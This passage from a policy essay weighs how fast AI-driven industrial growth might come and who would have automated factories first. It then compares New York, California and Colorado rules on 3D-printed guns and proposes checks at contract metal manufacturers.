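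Over ten years, an economy that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold, while one that doubles every six years grows about threefold. But growth also depends on how much of the output people reinvest. In the invented example, if they consumed half of the $70, doubling would take two years, and the economy would grow about 32-fold in ten years.

Binder's calculation assumes AI and robots that can do nearly all human work. A commentator who reposted an interview with him (Moorhouse 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) objected that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. That objection seems right, because the tables describe how industries supply each other today and can't be used to predict when a robot will be able to repair a furnace.

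### The case for slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect much slower change. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI's large economic effects will come "on the timescale of decades", as quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, because a capable model is only the first step. In slides based on the essay, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the spread of those products. People first have to start using a product, and then adapt their work to it.

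In a later guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor criticised readers who had come round to their view because GPT-5 disappointed them. They thought a single release was too little evidence to change anyone's mind. By the same logic, the much stronger models of 2026 do not directly refute their argument.

The speed of adoption is better evidence, and it differs between software and industry. Binder notes that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code, a fast change by any historical standard. Factories have changed more slowly, and the Census data on American manufacturers and the shell plant at Mesquite suggest that automating them takes time.

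Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore more convincing about the next few years of manufacturing than about programming. Binder's argument applies later, if robots become good enough to do the work. The two views conflict mainly over what happens in between, because AI could also help develop robots and build the first automated factories faster. If it does, slow progress in the first few years would be weak evidence that progress will stay slow throughout the decade.

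### Who would have the machines first

Davidson and MacAskill, in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, divide the industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots reproduce themselves without people, and eventually factories build things atom by atom. A small group can already do a modest version of the first phase by following a model's instructions on what to try next. But self-reproducing industry would need mines, power stations, chip factories and everything that supplies them, and no group of a few hundred people owns these.

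States and large companies would therefore have the new capacity first. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian governments might have an advantage, so that a country could lose the race to advanced AI but still win the race to build industry. They also ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. Automated factories might remove much of the shortage of skilled staff in a middle-sized state with money but too few engineers, as Libya was. Such factories could help that state more than any chatbot, if the countries that built them were willing to sell.

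Small groups would benefit later and indirectly, as the machines became cheap. Machines can spread quickly. If the estimates for 3D printers are right, their number has doubled about every two years since 2012, while the number of robots most recently took three times as long to double. But cheap machines spread because many ordinary people want them, as they do desktop plastic printers, and there is no consumer market for enrichment plants. Cheap automation would help a small group most with drones and simple metal parts, and least with fissile material.

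Faster industrial growth would also give governments more interceptors, sensors and patrol boats, though that would not necessarily make them safer from a small attack.

### Rules for printers and workshops

If anyone can make a part from a file, governments can try to control the file, the printer or the person. A New York law signed on 27 May 2026 targets all three. The law makes it a crime to possess or share blueprints for illegal printed guns, and it will require printers sold in the state to block attempts to print such guns (*As California Debates AB 2047, New York’s Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*). The printer would compare each file with a library of gun parts and reject close matches. That requirement starts in 2029, or later if the state's experts decide the technology is not ready.

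California passed a weaker version on 26 September. Its rule depends on ASTM International, a standards body, publishing a standard for blocking software. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that the state must then decide whether the technology is feasible, and has up to 24 months to issue requirements, which take effect a year later. Even if a standard appeared by July 2027 and the state approved it at once, the rule might not apply until mid-2030. If no standard exists by July 2029, the state can stop looking for one. *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that existing machines are exempt.

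Supporters have a reasonable case for blocking guns before they are printed, since unmarked weapons are hard to trace afterwards. Everytown for Gun Safety, a campaign group, found that recoveries of printed guns in 20 cities had risen nearly tenfold or more in five years (quoted in Thubron, *California passes bill requiring gun-blocking software in 3D printers*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that the software cannot do what the law requires (EFF). Critics also expect it to block innocent parts that resemble gun parts, and to expose users' designs to outside inspection. UNIDIR likewise notes that blocking software needs constant updates for new designs and can be circumvented, though AI might help with both problems.

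Colorado took a simpler approach and made it a crime to knowingly print a gun or component that could work. This puts no burden on other users, but the police have to find the gun or its maker first. UNIDIR wants more laws against blueprints, like those in Australia, Canada and Singapore, combined with better intelligence sharing. Veillon thinks removing files achieves little on its own, because they reappear within hours. He sees more value in lawsuits that break up designer networks and in controlling the materials a printer cannot make.

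These rules would do little to control drones, because a printed frame for an attack drone can be identical to one for a camera drone, whereas a gun's receiver has a fairly distinctive shape. The laws also rely on the printer as the point of control, which is hard to justify when there are more than 3 million printers, many of them already in people's homes.

Checks are more promising at contract manufacturers, the firms that cut or print metal parts to order, at least for large or difficult parts. Far fewer firms can print a large engine than a plastic bracket, and they already deal with each customer by name. A government could require them to verify who is ordering and to report suspicious designs, much as banks have to report suspicious payments. However, a workshop may not recognise what a single part is for, the checks would delay ordinary customers, and some orders would move to countries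 without such rules. AI could help workshops recognise weapon parts by comparing drawings with known examples. Limiting the duty to unusual parts and the few machines able to make them would keep delays for ordinary customers small and leave a buyer fewer foreign workshops to turn to.
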